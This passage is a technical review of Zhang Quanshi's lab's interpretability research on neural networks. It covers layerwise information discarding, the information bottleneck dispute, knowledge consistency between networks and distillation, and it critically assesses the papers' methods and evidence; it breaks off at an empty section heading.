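# Measuring what neural networks learn: information discarding, knowledge consistency and distillation in Zhang Quanshi's lab

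## The question and the ideas it rests on

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what a trained neural network has learned and how it arrives at its outputs. Many of its methods produce pictures, such as heat maps of the pixels that contributed most to a decision. Between 2019 and 2022, Zhang Quanshi's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published methods that instead quantify the "knowledge" inside a network. They measure how much of an image each layer discards, how much of one network's features a second network can reproduce, and how many regions of an image a network relies on.

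Zhang is an associate professor at the university's John Hopcroft Center and leads an explainable AI group there. According to Zhang's short biography, the group is called the Lab for Interpretability and Theory-Driven Deep Learning. The biography also lists a 2014 doctorate from the University of Tokyo and a postdoctoral post at the University of California, Los Angeles.

Engineers usually judge a classifier by its test accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples held back from training. The lab wanted a second measure that applies to the layers inside the network. Liang, Li and colleagues (2019) argued in *Knowledge Consistency between Neural Networks and Beyond* that leaked data and shifted datasets make accuracy a poor guide to whether a network's representations are correct. Leakage happens when training and test examples share a clue unrelated to the task. For example, if every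 photograph of one bird species in both sets shows the same kind of branch, a network that recognises the branch will score as well as one that recognises the bird, but it will fail on photographs of the bird without the branch.

The papers appeared in this order, according to dblp's *Quanshi Zhang*, an entry in a bibliography of computer science:

- 2019: Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP*, measured how the layers of language-processing networks use the information in each input word. Zhang was a co-author.
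- June 2019: Ma, Zhang and colleagues, in *Quantifying Layerwise Information Discarding of Neural Networks*, carried the idea over to the pixels of images. This was a draft.
- August 2019: Liang and colleagues posted their method for comparing two networks, under the earlier title *Knowledge Isomorphism between Neural Networks*. The ICLR conference published it in 2020.
- March 2020: Cheng, Chen and colleagues, in *Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge*, counted image regions to explain distillation. The CVPR conference published the paper that year.
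- 2022: the ICML conference published a rewritten version of the June 2019 draft, *Quantification and Analysis of Layer-wise and Pixel-wise Information Discarding*, by Ma, Zhang and colleagues.
- August 2022: Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Knowledge in a DNN to Explain Knowledge Distillation for Classification*, extended the 2020 paper to text and 3D data. The journal *IEEE TPAMI* printed it in 2023.

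### Features and entropy

A neural network is a chain of simple functions called layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of adjustable weights, and passes the result through a fixed non-linear function. The most common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The first layer receives the pixels of an image, and the last outputs a score for each class. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over many passes through the data, called epochs, until the scores agree with the labels.

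A layer's feature is the vector of numbers it outputs for a given input. If $x$ is the input image and $h$ stands for all the layers up to and including that layer, the feature is $f = h(x)$. Features are large. The one that Liang and colleagues examined in ResNet-34, a standard image classifier, is a 14 × 14 grid with 256 numbers in each cell, or 50,176 numbers.

Raw features are hard to compare between networks. In a toy example from Liang and colleagues, if you shuffle the elements of a feature and change the next layer's weights to undo the shuffle, the feature looks completely different but the network computes exactly what it did before. A useful measure of knowledge should give the same result for both versions.

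For its measures of discarding, the lab turned to entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. When a quantity takes finitely many values with probabilities $p_i$, its entropy is $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero. Brightness varies continuously, so an integral replaces the sum. For a Gaussian, the bell-shaped distribution, with standard deviation $\sigma$, the integral gives

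$$H = \log \sigma + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi e).$$

The second term is a constant, about 1.42 with natural logarithms, so $H$ is the logarithm of the distribution's width plus that constant. In the lab's papers, $\sigma$ is the width of the noise that one can add to a pixel without changing the feature much. A large $\sigma$ means that the layer's feature depends little on that pixel.

Unlike the entropy of a coin toss, this entropy can be negative, and it depends on the unit of measurement. Noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 has an entropy of about −0.88. On a scale from 0 to 255, the same noise has $\sigma = 25.5$ and an entropy of about 4.66. A single value therefore doesn't show how many bits a network has discarded. Differences between values don't depend on the scale, since doubling the width of the noise adds $\log 2$, about 0.69, on either one. The values are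 useful only for comparison, and the inputs must share a scale and a size. In their 2022 paper, Ma and colleagues compare overall totals only between networks with the same dataset and input size.

The lab wanted a measure it could compare across layers. In the 2022 paper, Ma and colleagues complain that the magnitudes of existing heat maps are too unstable from layer to layer to reveal a trend. Input noise has the same unit whichever layer is studied. This removes one obstacle to a fair comparison, but the experimenter must still decide how large a change in one layer's feature is equivalent to a given change in another's.

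### The information bottleneck and its disputed phases

Why should anyone expect a good network to discard its input? The lab's answer comes from the information bottleneck theory of Naftali Tishby and colleagues. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed the underlying method in 1999, and Tishby and Zaslavsky applied it to deep networks in 2015. It relies on mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another:

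$$I(X;T) = H(X) - H(X \mid T).$$

Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the label and $T$ the feature of some layer. A good feature has a high $I(T;Y)$, because it predicts the label, and a low $I(X;T)$, because it carries little else. In the theory, a feature's score is $I(T;Y) - \beta I(X;T)$, where $\beta$ sets the penalty for each unit of input information kept. In a bird classifier, a feature scores higher if it keeps the wing pattern and discards the branch.

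In 2017 Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tracked both quantities while a small network trained. They reported that the layers first gained information about the input and the label, in a fitting phase, and then lost information about the input, in a compression phase. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory* (2021) calls the second phase surprising, since the training procedure contained no explicit regularization to encourage it. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed it to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, which updates the weights from a few randomly chosen examples at a time. They also proposed that compression is why deep networks generalize, meaning they do well on examples they have not seen.

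Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, disputed all of these claims. They first used the original code to reproduce the two phases in a network with layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units, which learned a yes-or-no classification of 4,096 input patterns. Its units used tanh, a function that flattens out at −1 and 1. When the researchers replaced tanh with ReLU, information about the input rose throughout training and the compression phase disappeared.

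Saxe and colleagues traced the difference to how the information is measured. In a network without noise, the mutual information between the input and a continuous feature is generally infinite. To get a finite number, the experimenter sorts the outputs into bins, 30 of them in the tanh case. The network itself does not use these bins. Saxe and colleagues worked through a model with a single hidden unit that multiplies a Gaussian input by a weight and applies tanh. As the weight grows, the outputs first spread over more bins and the information rises. Then nearly all the outputs move close to −1 or 1, two bins hold almost everything, and the information falls to about one bit. The same happens in trained tanh networks as their weights grow. A ReLU has no upper limit, so its outputs keep spreading. The abstract of the journal version of *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*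 attributes the theory's claims to assumptions made to obtain a finite number.

Saxe and colleagues also found evidence against the other two claims. Compression was just as strong when they computed each update from the whole dataset, which leaves no randomness in the updates. Linear networks generalized without compressing, and tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed while overfitting.

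Tishby's tutorial slides of September 2018 still present the random dynamics of training as the mechanism of compression. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) replied more directly on the measurements in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*. Using estimators that adapt to the range of a network's activity, they found compression even without saturating functions such as tanh. But the amount varied greatly with the random starting weights, and only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalization. These results show that compression can happen in a ReLU network, but they do little to support it as a general law.

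Later measurements gave conflicting results. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports no compression in standard convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, even with tanh. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) avoids the binning problem by studying quantized networks, whose units take only finitely many values, so the information can be calculated exactly. It found compression in the output layer, and in the last hidden layer when that layer used tanh, but not in ReLU hidden layers. However, *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks* (2023) cites work from 2021 that found both phases by measuring information in the weights. The exact calculation seems the most relevant of these to Zhang's lab, because the lab's image classifiers (AlexNet, VGG and ResNet) use ReLU in their hidden layers.

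The lab's general premise, that networks drop input irrelevant to the task, still holds. Saxe and colleagues tested a linear network on 30 useful inputs and 70 useless ones. Information about the useless inputs rose at first and then fell while the network was still fitting the useful ones, but the total information about the input never went through a compression phase.

The claim about timing is more open to challenge. Cheng and colleagues cite the theory to support the claim that a network first learns many visual concepts and later discards those that do not help, which they call taking detours. They add that, strictly speaking, a network learns and discards concepts throughout training, so the claim does not require two separate phases. The initial rise in the linear network even resembles a detour. But the lab still has to show detours in its own measurements, because the theory is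 not a substitute for that evidence.

Those measurements also differ from Tishby's, which use mutual information. Ma and colleagues point out in the 2019 draft that mutual information is calculated over the inputs and features of all samples and is difficult to compute. Their entropy covers only a small neighbourhood around one image, so it is easier to compute and lets them assign a value to each pixel. The argument about bins does not apply to it, but it too depends on noise that the experimenter supplies.

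### Distillation and born-again networks

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another that is already trained, the teacher. The student is usually smaller, and the aim is for it to perform better than it would if it learned from the labelled data alone. To see what the teacher contributes, the lab compares the student with a baseline network of the same architecture trained without a teacher.

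A student can learn by imitating its teacher's outputs, an approach that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues made popular. An ordinary label is a "hard target". For a photograph of a crow, it gives 1 to crow and 0 to every other species. A teacher's output is a "soft target". It might give 0.80 to crow, 0.15 to raven and the rest to other birds, so the student can also learn that crows look like ravens. Hinton and colleagues credited the success of distillation to these soft targets.

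Alternatively, the student can imitate one of the teacher's intermediate features. If $f_T(x)$ and $f_S(x)$ are the teacher's and student's features for the same image $x$, training pushes $f_S(x)$ towards $f_T(x)$, for example by reducing the squared distance $\|f_S(x) - f_T(x)\|^2$. This is a much stricter requirement than imitating the output, because the student must reproduce thousands of numbers per image instead of one per class.

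Zhang and colleagues mainly set out to explain distillation in which the student matches the teacher's features. They argue that matching the teacher's outputs instead gives more weight to examples on which the teacher is confident and conveys very little about its detailed features. Their account therefore does not explain Hinton's original recipe, which matches outputs, and the rival explanations they list remain possible. These include Furlanello and colleagues' suggestion that distillation re-weights the training examples, and the view that soft targets act like label smoothing, which blurs the hard labels to keep a network from becoming overconfident.

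Born-again networks, which Furlanello and colleagues introduced in 2018, make the puzzle harder. The student has the same architecture as its teacher, yet can outperform it. Zhang and colleagues expect a teacher to have more to pass on because it usually has a more complex architecture or more training data. A born-again student's teacher has neither advantage if both learn from the same data. Liang and colleagues studied this case with their method for comparing networks.

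### Three meanings of "knowledge"

There is still no agreed definition of the knowledge in a network, as the lab acknowledged in *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024). The lab's papers from 2019 to 2022 use the word in three ways. In the 2019 draft by Ma and colleagues, a layer's knowledge is the amount of input information that has reached it. For Liang and colleagues, it is the set of visual concepts that the layer's features encode, regardless of the numbers that encode them. Zhang and colleagues count "knowledge points", which are units of the input, such as small squares of an image, from which the network discards much less information than from other units.

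## How much of the input each layer ignores

The lab first measured information discarding in networks that process language, which represent each word as a vector of numbers called an embedding. Guan and colleagues added random noise to the embeddings and looked for the largest amount each embedding could receive before a chosen layer's feature changed much. In the sentence "It is very funny!", a network that classifies sentiment should tolerate little noise on "funny" but a lot on "it", which would mean that the layer has discarded most of the information about "it".

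If each of the $K$ elements of word $i$'s embedding receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the noise has $K$ times the entropy of a single such Gaussian. An optimiser adjusts the standard deviations to maximise the total entropy, with a penalty for changing the feature. Summing the entropies over words assumes that the words are independent given the feature, a simplification that other explanation methods also make.

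Guan and colleagues tried the method on a task with a known solution. They trained an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one item at a time, to reverse strings of the letters a, b, c and d. As it wrote a reversed string, its last hidden layer mainly kept information about the letters it had just written and the input letters around the one it had to write next, which is what the task requires. Gradient maps showed the same pattern less clearly.

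The results on real text are harder to interpret. BERT, a network pre-trained on a large body of text, correctly classified 93.2% of sentences from film reviews, while three networks trained from scratch correctly classified 82.0% to 84.9%. BERT relied on words such as "film" and "comedy", while the others often relied on "and", "the" and "a". Guan and colleagues attribute BERT's success partly to its ability to discard meaningless words in its first layers. But BERT also had the advantage of pre-training, so the discarding could be a by-product of whatever made it accurate. *A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification* (2022) describes a later visual tool that also uses a word-information measure and helps experts trace the causes of wrong classifications.

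### From words to pixels

Ma and colleagues applied the idea to images and changed the test for whether a feature has "hardly moved". They objected that Guan and colleagues had set no explicit range for this movement, so features in two layers might be allowed to move by different amounts. Their replacement, computational information discarding (CID), has four steps.

1. Add independent Gaussian noise to every pixel of an image $x$, with its own width $\sigma_i$ for each pixel. Pixel $i$ then has the Gaussian entropy $H_i = \log\sigma_i + C$, where $C$ is the constant of about 1.42, and the CID of the image is the sum of the $H_i$.
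2. Measure how strongly the layer responds to noise in general. For this, give all pixels the same tiny noise of width $\xi$, and divide the average squared movement of the feature by $\xi^2$. The result is the normaliser $\delta_f^2$.
3. Allow the feature an average squared movement of $\beta\,\delta_f^2$. The 2022 experiments used $\beta = 1.5\times10^{-4}$, so the feature may move about as far as it would if every pixel received noise of width 0.012.
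4. Find the widths that maximise the total entropy within this allowance, by gradient descent on

$$\text{Loss}(\sigma) = \frac{1}{\delta_f^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|h(x') - f\|^2 - \lambda\sum_i H_i ,$$

where $x'$ is the noisy image. The experimenter adjusts the weight $\lambda$ until the movement matches the allowance.

Reconstruction uncertainty (RU) uses the same noisy images but adds a decoder, a second network that rebuilds the image from the feature. The RU of pixel $i$ is $\tfrac12\log \mathbb{E}\,(x_i - \hat{x}'_i)^2 + C$, where $\hat{x}'_i$ is the pixel's rebuilt value. The optimiser now picks the noise widths that maximise the total RU.

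CID and RU can disagree in either direction. Suppose a layer gives zero weight to one pixel of a white wall. The pixel's CID is infinite, but its RU is low because the decoder can infer its colour from its neighbours. Conversely, if a layer's feature is the sum of all the pixels, each pixel's CID is finite because the layer uses it, but its RU is high because the decoder can't recover it from the sum.

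Concentration is the average $H_i$ over background pixels minus the average over object pixels, so it rises as a layer discards more information about the background relative to the bird. Ma and colleagues cropped these images to 1.5 times the width and height of the object's bounding box to keep some background in view. The box fills about 44% of each cropped image.

### A linear example

This example, which is not from the papers, shows what CID measures. A layer multiplies a two-pixel image by a weight matrix. The first pixel's column of weights has length 4 and the second's has length 1. Noise of widths $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ in the two pixels moves the feature by an average squared distance of $16\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2$, and the normaliser is $16 + 1 = 17$. With $\beta = 0.01$, the allowance is 0.17.

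The total entropy is greatest when each pixel uses half of the allowance, so $16\sigma_1^2 = \sigma_2^2 = 0.085$. The widths are then 0.073 and 0.292, and the entropies are about −1.20 and 0.19. The entropies differ by 1.39, which is $\log 4$, where 4 is the ratio between the two lengths. If you multiply all the weights by 4, the movement and the normaliser both grow 16-fold, so the entropies stay the same.

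A real layer is not linear, but for small noise it behaves almost as if it were. Ma and colleagues rely on this themselves when they centre the noise on the original image. The length of a pixel's column then becomes the size of the feature's gradient with respect to that pixel, meaning how fast the feature changes as the pixel changes. With $n$ pixels,

$$H_i \approx C + \tfrac12\log\frac{\beta\,\delta_f^2}{n} - \log\left\|\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i}\right\| .$$

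For small noise, then, CID is a normalised logarithm of gradient size with the sign reversed. This weakens the claim by Ma and colleagues that their method differs in essence from earlier attribution methods, many of which use gradients. CID still differs from many of these methods in using the gradient of a whole feature rather than of one class score. It also averages over noise, and for pixels that the layer nearly ignores, the noise can grow too wide for the approximation to hold.

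When the $H_i$ are summed, the overall strength of the layer's response cancels out, so the total depends only on $\beta$, the number of pixels and how unevenly the response is spread over them. The total is lowest when every pixel has the same influence, however weak. A high total therefore means that the layer's sensitivity is concentrated on a few pixels, which is not quite the same as having lost information.

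In this approximation the constants cancel, so concentration is the logarithm of the ratio of the typical gradient on the object to the typical gradient on the background. A value of 0.69 means that the layer is about twice as sensitive to a typical object pixel as to a typical background pixel.

### The rescaling test

Ma and colleagues' main evidence that CID and RU allow fair comparison between layers comes from a VGG-16 they trained on CUB200-2011, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species. In pairs of neighbouring convolutional layers, they divided the weights and biases of the first layer by 4 and multiplied the weights of the second by 4. These changes cancel, so the network's output stays the same. (The 2022 paper also multiplies the second layer's biases by 4, but this is probably a misprint, because it would change the output. The 2019 draft does not include it.) The rescaling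 changed the magnitudes of gradient maps and of two other kinds of heat map, CAM and Grad-CAM, but did not change CID or RU.

This result comes from the normaliser and has little to do with entropy. A gradient map divided by its average magnitude would pass the same test. The failure of the raw maps is still a good reason to be careful when comparing their magnitudes between layers.

A slightly different rescaling changes the result of CID. Suppose the layer in the linear example outputs $4x_1$ and $x_2$. If only the first output is divided by 4, and the next layer's weights on it are multiplied by 4, the network still computes the same function, even with a ReLU between the layers. But both columns now have length 1, so the gap of $\log 4$ between the pixels disappears. In an appendix, Ma and colleagues concede that CID is sensitive to the magnitude of each element of a feature. They defend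 this by arguing that a pixel with a smaller effect on the feature contributes less to the output. In the example, however, the rescaling reduces the first pixel's effect on the feature without changing its contribution to the output.

### What happened to damaged, pruned and distilled networks

For the 2019 draft, the lab damaged three residual networks, ResNet-20, ResNet-32 and ResNet-44, before training them on the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset. Residual networks have skip connections, which carry a feature past a block of layers unchanged. To damage the networks, the researchers inserted a block that had no skip connection and squeezed the feature through eight channels. In other experiments they pruned a VGG-16, removing most of its weights, and trained AlexNets, an older and shallower design, with a VGG-16, a ResNet-18 or a ResNet-34 as teacher. They also trained an AlexNet on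 adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause errors.

| Comparison | Effect on discarding | Interpretation by Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged against intact residual networks | Usually higher, above all at the inserted block | The measure detects a flaw in the architecture |
| Pruned against full VGG-16 | Lower | The network is worse at removing redundant pixels |
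| AlexNet with a teacher against AlexNet without | Lower | Distillation preserves more information |
| AlexNet with adversarial training against ordinary AlexNet | Higher | Consistent with greater robustness |

The first result is a useful check because a narrow block ought to lose information, and the measure rose there. Across the results, though, more discarding is not consistently good or bad. It indicates damage in a residual network but robustness in an AlexNet, and less discarding counts as a benefit of distillation but a drawback of pruning. CID can describe a difference between two networks, but an engineer would need other evidence to choose the better one.

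The evidence for a link with robustness is also weak. Ma and colleagues measured the smallest adversarial change that altered the classification for the full VGG-16 and three pruned versions. With 38.0% of the weights left, CID fell by 0.003 and the necessary change grew slightly, from 0.00276 to 0.00281, the opposite of the claimed trend. With 12.8% left, CID was 0.005 below the original and the change was 0.00254. Only the version with 8.0% left differed clearly, with CID 0.033 below the original and a change of 0.00109, so the trend depends almost entirely on that network. The linear approximation also gives a reason to doubt the link, because the total leaves out the layer's overall sensitivity, on which robustness depends.

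Ma and colleagues also built autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, from the same three ResNets. The autoencoders' CID curves resembled those of the classifiers. If CID measured the loss of information the task does not need, the curves should differ, because an autoencoder has to keep the whole input while a classifier needs only enough information to pick a class. Their similarity suggests that CID depends more on the architecture than on the task, at least in these networks.

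Concentration was a better indicator of network quality. Networks with higher accuracy usually had higher concentration, and the VGG networks focused on the bird more than AlexNet did in their upper layers, though less in their lower ones. But when the researchers damaged VGG-16 and VGG-19 in the 2022 paper by cutting one convolutional layer to four filters, concentration rose slightly. They suggest that a network with so few filters learns fewer and simpler features that happen to be more discriminative. Even if they are right, higher concentration does not always indicate a better network.

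CID worked well as a heat map when Ma and colleagues used it to locate birds in uncropped photographs. The score was the share of pixels in the bird's bounding box that the map marked as important. CID scored 0.578 on VGG-16, against 0.507 for Grad-CAM, and 0.493 on ResNet-50, against 0.367 for CAM. This use depends only on the ranking of pixels within one image, so the doubts about comparing totals do not apply.

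### Independent noise, single images and the background

CID assumes that the noise on each pixel is independent. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that real pixels are not independent and adopt the assumption for convenience. It can cause CID to miss much of the information a layer discards. If a feature is $x_1 + x_2$, raising the first pixel and lowering the second by the same amount leaves the feature unchanged, however large the amount. Independent noise excludes such paired changes, so CID stays finite even though they can be unlimited in size. The same problem arises in any layer with fewer outputs than inputs. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a layer with 4,096 outputs must ignore a vast number of their combinations.

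The method also adds noise to one image at a time. This noise looks like static, and a layer may suppress static while responding strongly to a change in wing colour. Averaging over many photographs gives a steadier number, but that number still measures the response to static. This limitation undermines a proof in the 2022 paper that high concentration goes with efficiency in the sense of information bottleneck theory. The proof substitutes CID for the uncertainty about the input across the whole dataset. It also treats the shares of discarded information relevant to the label as constant, although they could differ between networks.

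Finally, concentration treats the object as relevant and the background as irrelevant. Ma and colleagues say it does not suit tasks that depend on the background. Bird classification may partly depend on it, since open water behind a bird makes a gull more likely than a woodpecker. A low concentration can therefore mean that a network has failed to find the bird, or that it has learned a real link between species and habitat.

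### Knowledge as interactions

The lab has since adopted a different definition of knowledge. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* argues that mutual information measures only the overall amount of information in a feature and cannot separate what a layer has newly learned from what it has forgotten. The same objection applies to CID. The paper instead defines knowledge as a set of interactions between input variables, such as image patches or words in a sentence.

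To find the interactions, the researchers mask some of the variables and record the network's score $v$ for the correct class. The AND interaction of a set $S$ is

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(x_T),$$

where $x_T$ is the input with only the variables in $T$ left visible. Suppose that a dog classifier's score is 0 with eye and nose both masked, 1 with either one visible, and 5 with both visible. The interaction between them is $5 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 3$, the part of the score that appears only when the two occur together. An OR interaction takes effect when at least one of its variables is visible.

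These effects add up to the network's score for every possible masking. This is an algebraic identity that holds for any function, though the lab presents it as a guarantee of faithfulness. The empirical claim is that few interactions matter. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* reports about 21.8 salient interactions per image of a handwritten digit and 45.6 per CIFAR-10 image.

The researchers trained a linear classifier on each inner layer's features and extracted interactions from the classifier's scores. Early and middle layers usually contained most of the interactions behind the final output, along with many redundant ones, which later layers removed. This method describes discarding more specifically than CID can, because it identifies which combinations disappear.

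Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, extended the counts to larger models, including language models with up to 14 billion parameters. Ten input variables allow 2,048 possible interactions, and the average number of salient interactions ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across models. The 100 strongest interactions reproduced the scores for all 1,024 maskings almost exactly ($R^2$ = 0.997, where 1 is a perfect match).

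That is real compression, but the method favours it. The fitting procedure looks for the set of effects with the smallest total size, with twice as many candidate effects as scores to match. In the image tests, the researchers masked only the ten most active of 25 blocks, so the interactions describe only part of the network's dependence on the image. Zhang and colleagues also argue mathematically that few interactions will be salient if the average score rises steadily and smoothly as more variables become visible. Their bound includes a factor for effects that cancel out, and they measured this factor rather than deriving it. The argument doesn't depend on the architecture, so it should also apply to many functions that are not neural networks. Sparsity alone is therefore weak evidence that a network reasons in symbols.

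The lab's evidence on generalization is more informative. The lab trained two VGG-16 networks on separate halves of an image dataset and compared the interactions they had learned between input variables. The networks shared more than 70% of the effect of single variables, but only 32.75% of the effect of six-variable interactions. Interactions among more variables also grew stronger as a network began to overfit.

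Published criticisms of probing and masking apply to this method. Yonatan Belinkov warned in a 2022 review that probing classifiers, such as the linear classifiers on the inner layers, can find information that the network never uses. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* addresses this criticism by treating such redundancy as part of what it studies. This is reasonable, but an interaction that disappears between two layers may then have belonged only to the probe. Saachi Jain and colleagues showed in 2022 that masking can bias an image classifier, which may react more to the masked area than to what remains visible. The lab has proposed a way to learn better replacement values, but the 2024 image experiments used each pixel's average. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are only one possible representation of a network's inference and are not fully equivalent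 to the function it computes.

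## Whether two networks have learned the same things

Information discarding describes one network at a time. To compare two networks, Liang and colleagues tried to reconstruct one network's features from the other's. Suppose networks A and B are trained for the same task and given the same image. The part of B's feature that can be reconstructed from A's feature is consistent, and the rest is inconsistent. Liang and colleagues expected well-trained networks to converge on similar knowledge. If so, the consistent part should be reliable and the rest should be mostly noise.

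The result depends on how complicated the reconstruction is allowed to be. Liang and colleagues describe this by the reconstruction's order, which is the number of non-linear layers it needs. If network B's feature is a shuffled copy of network A's, a single matrix can undo the shuffle, so the two features are consistent at order 0.

As an example of order 1 (not from the paper), suppose A stores a number $u$ distributed symmetrically around zero, and B stores $|u|$. The best straight-line prediction of $|u|$ from $u$ is a flat line, so a linear map fails. One layer of ReLUs succeeds, because $|u| = \text{ReLU}(u) + \text{ReLU}(-u)$. In Liang and colleagues' setup, the result would still be off by a constant, because they shift every feature to a mean of zero and their reconstruction network has no constant terms.

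How well one network's features can be recovered from another's also depends on the direction of the map. B has lost the sign of $u$, so no map of any order can recover A's feature from B's. Liang and colleagues saw a similar asymmetry between two VGG-16 networks, one that classified 320 species of birds and dogs and one that only told birds from dogs. The first network's features reconstructed more of the second's than the second's did of the first's. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) counts two features as functionally similar for a task only if a good map exists in each direction.

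### The reconstruction network

The network that does the reconstruction, $g$, has $K+1$ branches, and branch $k$ contains $k$ ReLU layers. It takes the feature $x$ of one network and aims at the feature $x^*$ of the other. The top block is a plain matrix multiplication, $h^{(K)} = W^{(K)}x$. Each lower block combines the original input with the signal from the block above:

$$h^{(k)} = W^{(k)}\left[x + p^{(k+1)}\,\text{ReLU}\!\left(\Sigma_{(k+1)}^{-1/2}\,h^{(k+1)}\right)\right].$$

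The output is $h^{(0)}$. The matrix $\Sigma$ scales each element of the signal to the same variance, so the single number $p^{(k+1)}$ controls how much of the non-linear signal gets through. Training minimises

$$\text{Loss} = \|g(x) - x^*\|^2 + \lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(p^{(k)}\right)^2.$$

The second term penalizes the use of non-linear branches. A branch with more ReLUs contributes only if it reduces the error by more than the penalty, so the linear branch fits most of what a linear map can fit.

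By recording which numbers each ReLU set to zero, Liang and colleagues can trace each branch's contribution and split the target into

$$x^* = x^{(0)} + x^{(1)} + \dots + x^{(K)} + x^{\Delta},$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the component of order $k$ and $x^{\Delta}$ is the remainder. The sum is exact, but the orders are not fully separate, because the signal from a higher branch affects which numbers the ReLUs below it let through. The split also depends on $\lambda$. Liang and colleagues set it to 0.1 in most experiments and to 8.0 for AlexNet, whose features they considered noisy.

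### Blind spots and unreliable features

Liang and colleagues first used the method to diagnose a weak network, AlexNet, by comparing it with a stronger one, ResNet-34. Their accuracies on CUB200-2011 were 56.97% and 73.09%. A "blind spot" of AlexNet is the part of ResNet-34's feature that AlexNet's feature could not reconstruct, while the "unreliable" part of AlexNet's feature is what ResNet-34's could not reconstruct. Pictures of the features showed that AlexNet mainly encoded the bird's head and missed patterns on the torso.

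To test the blind spots, the researchers added them to the reconstruction made from AlexNet's feature and trained a new classifier on the sum. Accuracy rose by 16.1 points to about 73.07%. But by the paper's own decomposition, this sum is ResNet-34's feature, and the new classifier's accuracy almost exactly matches ResNet-34's own. The experiment therefore confirms that ResNet-34 has the better feature, which its accuracy already showed, but provides little evidence about the blind spots.

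The test of unreliable features has a related problem. A classifier trained on AlexNet's raw feature reached 60.3%, and one trained on the "cleaned" feature, which $g$ produces from ResNet-34's feature, reached 65.6%. The gain could come from removing noise or from using a network that recognises birds better. Reconstructing AlexNet's feature from a second AlexNet would have helped to separate the two explanations.

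An appendix to the paper states the assumption behind both terms, that strong networks encode true knowledge. But Liang and colleagues choose the strong network by its test accuracy, the measure they wanted to supplement. The method can't detect a flaw that both networks share. If both had learned to recognise the branch behind a bird, the method would count the branch as consistent, and therefore reliable, knowledge.

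### Networks of the same design

Comparing networks of equal strength avoids some of these problems. Liang and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same architecture and measured their instability. Instability is the variance of the remainder divided by the variance of the whole feature. A value of 0 means one network's feature reconstructs the other's perfectly.

When two networks were trained on the same data from different random starting weights, instability was 0.086 in AlexNet's fourth convolutional layer, 0.196 in VGG-16's last convolutional layer, and 0.776 in ResNet-34's. So more than three-quarters of the variation in ResNet-34's feature was specific to one training run. Liang and colleagues suggest that a deep network overfits when it has few training images, and that each run then learns something different.

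Their other stability experiment, which trained one network on each half of the data, fits this explanation poorly. If overfitting caused the instability, halving the data should have made it worse, but instability barely changed for AlexNet and VGG-16 and was only 0.275 for ResNet-34. Liang and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy, and until someone explains it, the figure of 0.776 is hard to rely on.

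Across the five layers Liang and colleagues studied, the linear component made up 78% to 96% of the combined variance of the reconstructed components. The penalty makes this outcome more likely, but the result still suggests that the non-linear orders, which they present as their advance on earlier methods, add fairly little.

Next they tested whether consistent features are better for classification. They reconstructed network B's feature from network A's, froze the result, and retrained B's upper layers on it. The table gives the percentage accuracy on CUB200-2011.

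| Network and layer | Better of the two originals | Order 0 only | Orders 0 and 1 | Orders 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, conv4-3 | 43.15 | 45.15 | 44.98 | 45.06 |
| ResNet-18 | 35.00 | 38.16 | 38.45 | 38.23 |
| ResNet-34 | 31.05 | 31.49 | 31.76 | 31.96 |
| ResNet-50 | 31.15 | 30.40 | 31.77 | 31.84 |

This is a fairer test than the one with AlexNet, because neither network is much stronger than the other. To address the objection that $g$ simply adds layers, Liang and colleagues trained $g$ without labels, kept it fixed while the classifier learned, and gave the original networks the same extra training. The gains are small for the deeper networks, at 0.9 points for ResNet-34 and 0.7 for ResNet-50. They may also depend on the particular pair of networks. The instructions for the experiments' code, which nexuslrf posted as *Knowledge Consistency*, list only two random seeds for this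 dataset.

These networks were also poor classifiers. ResNet-34 reached 31% here but 73% in the comparison with AlexNet. The researchers trained the networks in the table without pre-training, while the stronger ResNet-34 had probably been pre-trained. The results therefore show that reconstruction can help a badly overfitted network, but not that it would help a good one or that it works by removing noise. A feature that draws on two training runs may be better for the same reason that averaging two networks' predictions often helps.

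The largest gains came when the networks had learned more than the task required. Liang and colleagues trained pairs of networks on the 20 classes of Pascal VOC, then used them to classify only the six animal classes. ResNet-18 reached 37.7% accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning and 53.5% with the consistent features. When ResNet-18 networks trained on both birds and dogs had to classify only one of the two, the gain was about 6 points for birds and about 2 for dogs. Liang and colleagues attribute the gains to removing features meant for other classes. That is plausible, but they fitted $g$ to images from the classes of interest, which itself adapts the feature to the new task.

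### Pruned and born-again networks

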